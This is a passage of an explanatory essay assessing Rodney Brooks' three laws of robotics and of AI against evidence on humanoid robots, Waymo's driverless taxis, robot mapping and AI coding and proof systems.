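# Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics and His Case That Robots and AI Deploy Slowly

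## What the three laws say, and the first two: a robot's appearance and people's freedom to act

Rodney Brooks' three laws of robotics are rules of thumb about what makes a robot succeed or fail once customers pay for it and depend on it. Brooks, a roboticist with almost five decades in the field, published them on his blog in July 2024 in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*. He named them in honour of Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, his favourite science fiction writers when he was a boy.

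Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984 and directed its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, then the larger laboratory that succeeded it, from 1997 to 2007, according to MIT CSAIL's biographical page *Rodney Brooks*. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and founded Rethink Robotics, which sold factory robots until it closed in 2018. He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, a company he co-founded that builds wheeled robots for warehouses.

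His job at Robust.AI gives him a stake in the argument, because the company competes for capital with the makers of humanoid robots, which are shaped like people and usually have two arms and two legs. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, Brooks recalls venture capitalists asking why he bothered with wheels when humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. But his doubts about humanoids also rest on experience. His MIT group began building a humanoid in 1992, and Rethink sold thousands of robots with a human-like upper body.

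The laws run, in close paraphrase:

1. A robot's looks amount to a promise about its abilities and its intelligence. People will not accept a robot that falls short of the promise, so it should match it or do slightly better.
2. Where robots and people share a space, the robots must leave people their agency, meaning their freedom to do what they need to do. This matters most while a robot is failing, as every robot sometimes will.
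3. A robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after lab demonstrations of its task before it is cheap, and before its makers know its limits well enough for it to work 99.9% of the time. Each further decade adds another nine.

Asimov's three laws, from his stories of the 1940s, require fictional robots to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Brooks addresses his laws to the people who design and sell robots. The laws describe what customers will put up with, and a company that breaks one loses repeat buyers. Because they are claims about markets, sales figures and withdrawn products can count as evidence for or against them.

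All three laws depend on the difference between a lab demonstration and a deployed robot. Brooks writes that graduate students in a lab do everything they can to get the robot through its task, because they want to show that their technique is promising. A deployed robot has only the customer, or the customer's employee or relative, beside it. None of its designers is there when it makes its 8,354th attempt at a task that has worked many times before. Most robot videos in the news are lab demonstrations in this sense. They seldom reveal how many takes the makers needed or how well the robot can use the skill outside the scene shown. Some show a robot that a person is controlling remotely, or play at several times the robot's real speed.

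### Appearance as a promise

Brooks explains the first law with two iRobot products. The Roomba is a disk that can turn in place without hitting anything new and is low enough to clean under the overhang of kitchen cabinets. People who see it don't expect it to climb stairs or wash windows, and it does neither. The Packbot, a remote-controlled military robot, has tracks like a miniature tank and looks able to cross rubble. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, operators sent Packbots into the wrecked reactor buildings, where the robots opened doors, climbed littered staircases and pointed their cameras at pressure and temperature gauges in highly radioactive areas.

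Brooks chose both examples from his own company's successes, so they illustrate the law more than they prove it. The accompanying warning is easier to test. A robot that looks more capable than it is may attract investors interested in its potential and then disappoint customers, who pay for what it does now.

Humanoids are the obvious case, because their makers base their business plans on the promise. Brooks quotes the chief executive of Figure, a Californian humanoid company, who says the choice is between millions of specialised robots and one humanoid that serves millions of tasks. Tesla's chief executive has said that its humanoid, Optimus, could generate $30 trillion in revenue. Under this plan, an employer would not need to rearrange any work, because the robot would take a person's place. The promise then covers almost everything human hands can do.

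### Why Brooks expects hands and legs to fall short

The essay's argument begins with the history of robot hands. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst at MIT had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks. More than sixty years later, most robot hands are still two parallel fingers or a set of suction cups, and nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Humanoid companies hope to get past this with end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns from examples to turn input directly into the desired output. The method transformed speech recognition, image labelling and then language. Figure's *Project Go-Big* applies it to humanoids using video of people, and the company reports that a robot learned to navigate cluttered homes without any robot demonstrations. Brooks cites a press report that Tesla has workers wear rigs with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick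 things up.

Brooks thinks this is the wrong data. He argues that the data behind the three earlier successes was less raw than it looks, because engineers gave each network a signal that already suited human senses. Speech recognisers receive sound split into frequency bands, a method that came from telephone engineers' efforts to keep whatever a listener needs. Image networks have a layered structure that Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to carry speech across time and distance. Touch has no such tradition, since nobody has developed a technology to capture a touch, store it, send it elsewhere and play it back.

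Cameras miss a great deal about how people use their hands. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed with anaesthetic, and she takes four times as long. She fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a loose match from the table and struggles to turn the one she finally gets, although she can see what she is doing and still feels force in her muscles. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, some 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

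He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. The usual method produces a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to current actions. People at least sometimes seem to follow a plan with stages, using touch to adjust each stage as they go. From these arguments and his third law, Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

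The argument is weakest in moving from how people do a task to how a machine must do it. A reader commenting on the essay objected that sceptics once said machines could not master language without experience of the things words refer to, and that large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, then mastered it without that experience. Brooks himself calls that result head-spinning. Another reader cited a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factories and nursing demand, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pull out the right object unseen. This is a fair answer to anyone who promises all of human dexterity, but it leaves open how much paid work a robot could do with much less.

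Legs are a separate problem. People store energy in their tendons and reuse it at the next step. Current humanoids are stiff, and they keep their balance by pumping large amounts of energy through powerful motors. If the robot recovers, its legs work the surplus off against the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs swing free with that energy and hit whatever is near. Brooks warns against taking comfort from the small humanoids that people stand beside at trade shows. Multiply every length of a robot by *s*, and its mass grows by *s*³. For the same acceleration, he reasons, the motors must put in *s*³ times the energy:

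- 1.5 times the size: 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times the energy
- twice the size: 2³ = 8 times the energy

A limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only by *s*², so the larger robot needs disproportionately thick legs, which push the real factor above eight. The derivation is informal, since force and energy are different quantities, but the result holds for the energy of limbs that move at equal speed. It underestimates the energy of a fall, because a robot twice as tall also drops twice as far, which makes the factor sixteen. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid while it walks.

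### Hurst's reply and the evidence of 2026

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) sums up Brooks' case in twelve points that anyone who believes the industry's promises has to accept. He wrote that the robots have done no practical work, that people remotely control them in every live demonstration of manipulation, that their batteries last minutes, and that they can neither get up after a fall nor recharge themselves. On 2 January 2026 Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of Agility Robotics, answered all twelve points by email, and Brooks added the answers to his post.

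Agility's humanoid, Digit, had by then moved over 140,000 totes (plastic warehouse bins) under a paid commercial contract. Hurst wrote that Digit works autonomously for customers and live on stage, gets up after falling, charges itself at a dock and runs for 90 to 120 minutes under heavy work. Brooks's list was wrong on these points about at least one company, but Hurst agreed with him on the larger ones. Digit has grippers instead of hands, and Hurst knows of no manipulator that is physically capable of human dexterity. People cannot yet touch the robot safely, so Agility plans for it to stop and sit down before anyone can reach it. Hurst said that use in homes is a decade or more away. Brooks accepted that Agility promises far less than the companies he was attacking. In effect, Agility follows the first law by playing down what Digit's humanoid body suggests it can do.

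Later figures from Agility and others show a small number of humanoids doing narrow tasks in real jobs. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up 432% from a year earlier. About 70% went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. That leaves roughly 7,500 for real-world work. By comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

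The jobs are simple. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes Digit lifting totes off mobile robots and setting them on conveyors at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. In a filing that Sellers cites, Agility reported that Digit moved about 25,000 totes at plants of the car-parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% operational accuracy. If that means two totes in a hundred go wrong, the failure rate is twenty times what Brooks's 99.9% allows. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots, which the company has since retired, placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW put up extra barriers and partitions around them.

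Agility's merger with a listed shell company valued it at $2.5 billion, although it had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, according to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. Agility also reports more than $300 million in orders, but GeekWire found that these come from one undisclosed customer, for 1,000 robots over three years, and depend on milestones. GXO's newer plan for up to 1,000 humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, also depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

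The first law would predict this gap between investors and customers. The disappointment that should follow has not clearly arrived, because most humanoids have gone to buyers who want to study or display them, and employers who want work done try the robot first. Agility charges about $500,000 for such a trial. Afterward, employers don't need to judge the robot by its appearance. Some go on to sign commercial agreements. Agility Robotics (2026) announced one with Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm after a pilot there. The law should apply more strongly in homes, where people buy on appearance and cannot run a pilot.

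The best evidence for homes is a test that Figure published in September 2026. Its robots tried to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes they had never been in. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task without a safety intervention by a person, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房*. The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, but the homes and objects were new to them. A version without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in only 9% of trials.

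The jump from 9% to 56% is evidence against Brooks' view, because it came from data about people, the kind of data whose value he doubted. The evidence is weaker because the chores may not require much dexterity. His essay quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who had already observed that a robot can fold towels without a sense of touch, using hands that only open and close and a precision of one to three centimetres. The robot also still fails at 44% of its jobs, which is too many for a household product.

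Figure has also moved towards Brooks's position on touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras among the inputs to its network. According to VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, a robot with that system has unscrewed bottle caps, picked single pills out of an organiser while its view was obstructed, and pushed set volumes from a syringe. These are lab demonstrations, but they weaken the charge that the companies collect only video. 1X, a rival, has also fitted its NEO home robot with touch-sensing hands, though Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. 1X takes orders for NEO at $20,000 and offers owners remote assistance, in which an expert supervises unfamiliar tasks. Some of the ability that buyers may expect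 from NEO's human shape will therefore depend on a remote worker.

Academic roboticists see progress in humanoids but share much of the doubt about them. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin told AIhub (2026) that the humanoids at RoboCup, a robot football tournament, now fall less and can play without people following them around. He still thinks humanoids are rarely the right solution, and he would use a robot on wheels to pick up a block and put it somewhere else.

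### Robots that get in people's way

The second law protects people who may never have chosen to deal with a robot. Brooks starts with hospitals, where delivery robots take dirty sheets and dishes off the patient floors to save nurses time. A robot that does not detect an emergency can block a gurney carrying a critically ill patient. On quieter days, the robots wait right in front of the lift doors. Brooks names no hospital and gives no numbers, so his examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Still, he reasons plausibly that nurses take pride in urgent care and will not forgive a machine that obstructs it.

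Brooks uses driverless taxis as an example. Some in San Francisco blocked intersections until a remote operator attended to them. Others drove into fire scenes and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses. Firefighters can talk to a human driver and use their authority to get the car moved, but with an empty car they had nobody to talk to and no way to move it themselves. Brooks accepts that all machines break down, but he objects that these breakdowns left everyone nearby helpless.

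The largest case came after Brooks wrote the law. On 20 December 2025, a power cut began in San Francisco in the late morning and had spread across large parts of the city by nightfall. Local rules require drivers to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as if it had a stop sign at every entrance. Many driverless taxis run by Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, stood still instead, and they blocked junctions where many of their routes met.

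Waymo published an explanation three days later, which Brooks reprints in part. The company wrote that its cars can treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but that a car may first request a "confirmation check", which Brooks takes to mean that a person looks at its camera images and tells it what to do. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and cars sat in the road waiting for answers. Waymo then paused the service and had the cars pull over so it could return them to their depots in waves.

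Remote assistance of this kind works well when cars get into difficulty one at a time. In a blackout, a whole fleet needs help within the same hour, and a staff large enough for an ordinary Saturday is far too small. Brooks worries that an earthquake would be worse, because it could also bring down the mobile network and send the human helpers home to look after themselves.

Waymo announced a software update that tells its cars about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This addresses the second law but carries some risk, because Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution, and cars that request them less often will make more decisions without confirmation. Waymo also said it would expand its training for first responders, 25,000 of whom had already learned how to deal with its cars. Brooks regards this remedy as a further imposition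 because it gives police and firefighters extra work in a disaster, when they have the least time for it.

Brooks ends his account of the law by predicting that robots which do not respect people will "end up undeployed". Waymo's record does not support this, since its service kept growing after the incidents at fire scenes and the blocked intersections. Its rival Cruise did shut down, but General Motors suspended that service after a car dragged an injured pedestrian and Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems, which is a different failing from getting in people's way.

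The difference seems to depend on who pays. A hospital that buys a robot also employs the nurses it obstructs, so their complaints go straight to the customer. A taxi company earns its money from passengers, not from the firefighter or the driver stuck behind a stalled car, so they can hurt it only through permits, taxes or new rules. Brooks raises this possibility when he asks whether residents will get angry enough to have the services shut down. On public streets, the penalty for breaking the second law is political, and a company with enough contented riders may delay that penalty for years.

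## The third law: ten years to reach 99.9%, and ten more for each further nine

People forgive a robot more easily if it seldom fails. In his third law, Brooks estimates that a robot technology needs ten years after the lab demonstration to reach 99.9% reliability (three nines), about twenty to reach 99.99% (four nines) and about thirty to reach five nines. Within the first ten years, the technology should also become cheap and its limits well understood.

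The ten years are a minimum. Brooks writes that he has rarely seen a technology deployed in a robot less than ten years after its lab demonstration. So a product that took thirty years fits the law, and one that took five would count only as an exception. The schedule for nines is easier to test because it implies a success rate for every year after the tenth.

His reasons start with how robots differ from software. A computer carries out the same instruction in the same way every time, but a robot's success also depends on physical forces, the exact positions of nearby objects, and people, whose behaviour varies from day to day. Its makers cannot rehearse all of this in a lab, so they discover many failures only once the robot is in use, and then need years more to guard against each one. Meanwhile, customers expect a robot to work so reliably that they can take success for granted. Brooks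 thinks that if a customer feels the need to press the emergency stop, the people who built the robot have failed.

All this explains why reliability comes slowly, but not why each further nine should take ten years rather than four or twenty-five. Brooks offers no measurements to support the figure, which is his judgement after a long career of building and selling robots.

### The arithmetic of nines

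Brooks does not write the law as an equation. One natural reading of it, with *t* as the number of years since the lab demonstration, is:

failure rate = 10^−(2 + *t*/10), for *t* ≥ 10

The third law implies one failure in 1,000 attempts after ten years and one in 10,000 after twenty. If the failure rate falls by a constant percentage each year, it halves about every three years, since 10 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3. But a robot that improved in jumps could also gain one nine per decade.

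Take a robot that attempts 200 tasks a day:

| Success rate | Years since lab demonstration | One robot fails | A fleet of 1,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10 | every 5 days | 200 times a day |
| 99.99% | 20 | every 50 days | 20 times a day |
| 99.999% | 30 | every 500 days | twice a day |

The owner of a single robot may put up with a failure every five days if it only means a dropped box. A company that supports a thousand of them must pay people to sort out 200 failures every day. If the fleet grows tenfold, the company needs another nine of reliability to keep the daily number of failures the same.

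### Driverless cars from Munich to Waymo

Driverless cars have the longest public record for checking the law. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* describes a 1987 talk in which the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Brooks thinks most people began to see such cars as practical only after the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars that the US military research agency DARPA held in a mock town. In 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars, which took him onto Highway 101 south of San Francisco and safely back to the office.

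Waymo is now a large business by the standards of robotics. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported 3,000 vehicles in February, which drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. By October the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, its busiest month there so far, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Brooks still calls the scale tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. He writes that Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in the city, but that figure matches its national fleet. Bloomberg estimates cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) put just over 1,200 Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco area.

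Freeways best show the gap between a demonstration and a product. Brooks's 2012 ride was on a freeway, but Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, thirteen years later, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Six months later, Waymo stopped them because several of its cars had driven into sections closed for construction. It recalled its cars in June, and Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) puts the number at nearly 3,800. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that freeway rides resumed on 29 July.

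The fault recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Highway 101, the road Brooks had ridden on in 2012. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then halted freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101 and called the episodes largely isolated. The department saw a pattern that earlier corrections had not fixed, and it wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

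An ordinary stretch of freeway was already manageable in 2012. The trouble in 2026 came from what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each uncommon but together turn up all the time. A fleet of thousands meets many badly marked closures, though a single test car might go years without meeting one. The thirteen years between a successful ride and a public service fit Brooks's ten-year minimum, and the year that followed looks like the slow removal of failures he describes.

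### Where the count starts and what counts as a failure

Checking the schedule of nines is harder, because the answer depends on which event was the lab demonstration. The formula gives these failure rates for 2026, with Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides as the attempts:

| Start of the count | Failure rate in 2026 | Failed rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1987 | 10^−5.9, or 1 in 800,000 | one every two weeks |
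| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 10^−3.9, or 1 in 8,000 | 50 |
| Brooks's ride, 2012 | 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,500 | 160 |

The highest rate is about 300 times the lowest. Brooks's wording supports the later dates, since he counts from demonstrations of "the target tasks", and driving along a freeway is very different from running a taxi service in a city. But anyone free to choose among the three dates can make the law fit a wide range of results.

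The choice of unit matters even more. Going by Waymo's February figures, its cars drive about ten miles per ride, including the miles they drive empty. Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The benchmark for human drivers on comparable streets is 3.77. At ten miles per ride, Waymo has one injury crash in about 150,000 rides, or five nines, and people have one in about 27,000, or four nines. Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries was 0.01 per million miles, which is one in ten million rides, or seven nines. By either measure, Waymo is well ahead of the schedule that starts in 2007.

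Waymo does this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the list so others can check it. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about the roads where Waymo has recently had the most trouble. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Crash data also leave out most of what a customer would call a failure. Brooks took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and writes that the car rarely stopped at his door. He spent more than twenty minutes on the line with customer support about one recent ride, and the car still dropped him somewhere other than his house. If a taxi's job is to take people where they asked to go, the service has not reached its first nine, or 90%, for him.

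That November, a delivery truck was stopped on Brooks' steep street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked at the car to make it back up. It tried twice more before turning round and leaving, and he infers that a remote worker had directed it. Nobody was hurt, so the episode would not appear among the injury crashes.

### How much help the cars need

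Waymo's record looks far worse if every request for remote assistance counts as a failure. Brooks's explanation of the law supports this strict count, because he requires a deployed robot to work without intervention from the people who designed and built it. He also expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make money.

Waymo says its remote staff do not drive the cars. They answer specific questions from a car, which can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies that month how often their cars request help, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Brooks writes that people believe these requests happen "every few miles of driving" but names no source.

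Waymo's staffing figures allow a rough check of how often its cars request help. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 for each of the 70 people on duty. If a car requested help every five miles, each person would receive a request every 53 seconds on average. They could keep up if most requests needed only a glance at a camera image, like the confirmation checks that piled up in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, but not if requests usually took minutes. So either the cars request help less often than Brooks believes, or most requests are minor. A minor check that the car could have done without is hardly a failure in the same sense as driving into a construction zone.

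Remote workers' advice can be wrong. The Markey report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

One remote adviser for every 43 cars costs far less than a driver in each car, which weakens Brooks's economic worry. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks also counts the agents whom passengers can call and the gig workers who close doors left open, and the size of those groups is not public. He contrasts Waymo with his own company, Robust.AI, whose warehouse robots have no remote operators. Anyone nearby can grab one and steer it elsewhere. People still handle the awkward cases, but they are already in the building and paid by the customer. Robust.AI chose a job in which a failure has minor consequences and help is close by, so it can sell robots without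 the extra nines of reliability that a taxi needs.

### How fast the nines arrive

Waymo's crash comparisons give an early indication of the pace. In December 2023, after 7.1 million miles, the company reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. By June 2026 the figure was 82%. On Brooks's schedule, failures should have fallen by about 44% in those two and a half years, but Waymo's injury crashes did not fall relative to those of human drivers.

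That is weaker evidence of a standstill than it seems. Waymo moved into new cities in that period and changed how it calculates the benchmark. Its count also includes crashes that other drivers cause, which better software can only partly prevent. Rear-end collisions make up 88 of its roughly 180 injury crashes.

Waymo's record on serious-injury crashes has improved somewhat. The company reported 92% fewer of these crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer at 220 million. The reduction reached 95% at 271 million miles, but that figure is based on about three crashes, so one or two more would have changed it noticeably. The series is too short to show how long it takes to add a full nine.

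### Robot mapping

In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives a second case from his own research, a paper he presented in 1985 on how a mobile robot can build a map. As a robot moves through a building, it estimates its position, and small errors add up until the estimate has drifted far from the robot's true position. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it can measure the drift and correct all its estimates since the last visit. This step, called loop closing, is the basis of the mapping methods that drones and mobile robots use today.

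Raja Chatila and Jean-Paul Laumond, from Toulouse, presented the same idea at the same conference. They had tested it with sonar, while Brooks proposed using cameras and had run no experiments. A year later, Randall Smith and Peter Cheeseman published a much better way to handle the uncertainty. Hundreds of people then spent about twenty years making it work. Early this century, robots could map reasonably well with laser scanners but not yet with cameras. According to Brooks, the method took thirty years to start becoming practical, and his current company depends on it.

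The case supports his minimum of ten years, as any slow technology would. It is weaker evidence for his claim that each further nine takes another ten years. Brooks's paper was not a lab demonstration, so by his own definition the count of years for mapping with cameras starts later than 1985. He also credits the final advance to cheap graphics chips, which manufacturers made in huge numbers because deep learning needed them. Mapping had to wait for hardware from another industry, and the wait could have been much shorter or longer.

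### Whether large fleets can go faster

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on AI for driving, independently reached a similar view. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Dwarkesh Podcast), he called progress in self-driving a "march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine. He thinks the same holds for software in which mistakes have serious consequences.

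Karpathy measures work, however, so his claim matches Brooks' schedule only if the amount of work done per year stays the same. A company that hires more engineers or gives them better tools could gain a nine in less than a decade. The two claims also differ at the start. If a demonstration has one nine and a ten-year-old technology has three, Brooks' law gives two nines in the first decade and one in each later decade.

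Sergey Levine, who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, expects progress to speed up. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* describes his idea of a "self-improvement flywheel", in which robots collect experience as they work, improve from it, and are then used for more work. His median estimate for robots that can run a household entirely on their own is 2030. Levine and Brooks each have a company that benefits if investors agree with them.

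Figure's robots failed 44% of their trials in unfamiliar homes in September 2026. To meet the estimate and reach Brooks's 99.9% on the same chores by September 2030, they would have to halve their failure rate every five and a half months. On Brooks's schedule, the rate would halve every three years.

Still, the flywheel argument exposes a gap in the law. The law is stated in years, but engineers find failures through use, and a larger fleet gets more use in a year. At the fleet's average pace in February, one Waymo car would need 14 years to drive a million miles, while the whole fleet drove that far in less than two days. Waymo can now expect to see a fault that occurs once in a million miles several times a week, whereas a small test programme would have gone years without seeing it. Simulation could help further, because once a single car has encountered a rare situation, engineers can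 replay it thousands of times.

The construction zones suggest that faults can be hard to fix even after they are found. Waymo's total mileage grew twelvefold between June 2024 and June 2026, and by May 2026 the company knew that its cars entered closed lanes. The cars were still entering them six months later, after a recall and several corrections.

Waymo's plans will soon test the schedule. Stumpf cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times as many as in October 2026. To keep the daily number of failures from rising, Waymo would have to cut its failure rate to a fifth in about 14 months, which would take seven years at Brooks's pace.

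## From robots to AI in general: four time scales and doubts about early AGI

Brooks expects AI software to spread slowly too, although it has no motors to wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. In July 2024, Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, followed his laws of robotics with three more. In close paraphrase:

1. When an AI system performs one task, people immediately estimate how competent it is at related tasks, and they usually estimate far too high.
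2. Most successful AI systems have a human in the loop, perhaps the user, whose intelligence makes up for the system's mistakes.
3. Unless its makers carefully restrict how people use it, an AI system meets a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix.

He has since added that economies absorb new technology slowly and that today's methods may stop producing advances. Together these claims support his view that the world is far from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can.

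### One performance and general competence

The first law comes from an essay by Brooks (2017) on seven common errors in predicting AI. If a stranger says a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners assume the stranger can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer either question.

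The example is outdated because large language models (LLMs) now answer such questions easily. In the same essay, Brooks wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. By January 2026, he acknowledged that coding assistants had made real progress.

Still, the law is about people's estimates, and fluent systems can mislead even an expert. When Brooks first tried ChatGPT, he wanted to adapt an old compiler to Apple's new chips. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that had plausible names but did not exist. A programmer who could write such instructions would normally have known whether the functions existed.

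### Hidden helpers and open worlds

A search engine illustrates the second law. It offers several results and the user picks a good one, so the engine doesn't have to be right the first time. Other systems rely on people whom the customer doesn't see. Brooks describes a large online retailer's shops without checkouts, where customers took what they wanted and walked out. He says people in India spent an hour or more per customer watching videos to see what had gone into the basket.

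He explains the third law by contrasting chess with driving. Claude Shannon outlined a chess program in 1950, and in the 1990s IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs did not have to learn special cases one by one because faster computers let them search further ahead. This approach works in a closed world, where the program knows every piece and every legal move. Roads are an open world that contains tumbleweeds, blizzards and sheets of styrofoam. Human drivers deal with these using knowledge that has little to do with driving. Brooks argues that an AI system without such knowledge needs training for each of a million rare events.

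He adds that all the fixes are "AI-complete". When a reader asked what this meant, he explained that fixing the problem takes a more powerful AI system than the one the fix would produce. Researchers more often use the term for a problem that only human-level AI could solve. The law is too strong on either definition, because engineers fix some rare failures without such a system. A more defensible version would be that fixing cases one at a time never ends, and that a system with general knowledge would need far fewer fixes.

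Much then depends on whether LLMs have that knowledge. They are trained on much of what people have written, which at least includes descriptions of tumbleweeds and blizzards. Brooks doubts that this helps much, partly because he denies that LLMs can draw inferences from that text.

### Reasoning and the proofs of 2026

Brooks wrote in 2024 that LLMs "cannot reason at all". He also rejected the compromise that they reason differently from people, because he thought it led to gross failures in predicting how well the technology would work. He did not define reasoning. In 2017 he had warned about what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which have many meanings, and he listed "reason" among the words that mislead people about machines.

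Brooks falls short of his own standard, successful prediction, in mathematics, because anyone who accepted his claims in 2024 would not have expected two results from 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November.

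The best defence of his wider argument is that formal mathematics resembles chess. A proof-checking program can inspect every step, so an AI system can fail many times in private as long as it succeeds once. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. The checker rejects the failures, much as search engine users ignore bad results. A driverless taxi gets one attempt at each junction, and no program can certify in advance that it will be safe.

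But a checker does not find the proof. A chess program can list every legal move, while a mathematician has to choose among endless possible definitions and intermediate results, and random attempts would practically never produce a long proof. Choosing well enough to reach one is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. The proofs therefore refute "at all", but they don't show that the same systems can cope reliably with an open world.

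### Agents that work alone

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and small failure rates add up. If every step has to succeed and failures are independent, a task of 100 steps has these chances of success:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

So an agent that can do every step may still be unreliable at the whole job. The calculation underestimates agents that catch their own mistakes. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, which helps explain why agents succeeded early in software. Its tests will still miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

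Brooks attributes the improvement in coding assistants to "boxing in", or surrounding an LLM with mechanisms that limit what it can say and do. He thinks this helps more than further training. In Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, he predicts that LLMs will handle the language while other modules do the core work within guardrails.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This continued need for humans supports the second law, since few organisations have more skill or motive to automate programming. However, the 88% figure doesn't measure how much work the humans did. An engineer who spends ten minutes guiding a change that once took an eight-hour day is still counted as involved, but gets through 48 times as many changes.

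Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that the world is not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI programs. Both forecasts could hold even if each employer needs far fewer people.

### Four time scales

In August 2026, Brooks argued that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

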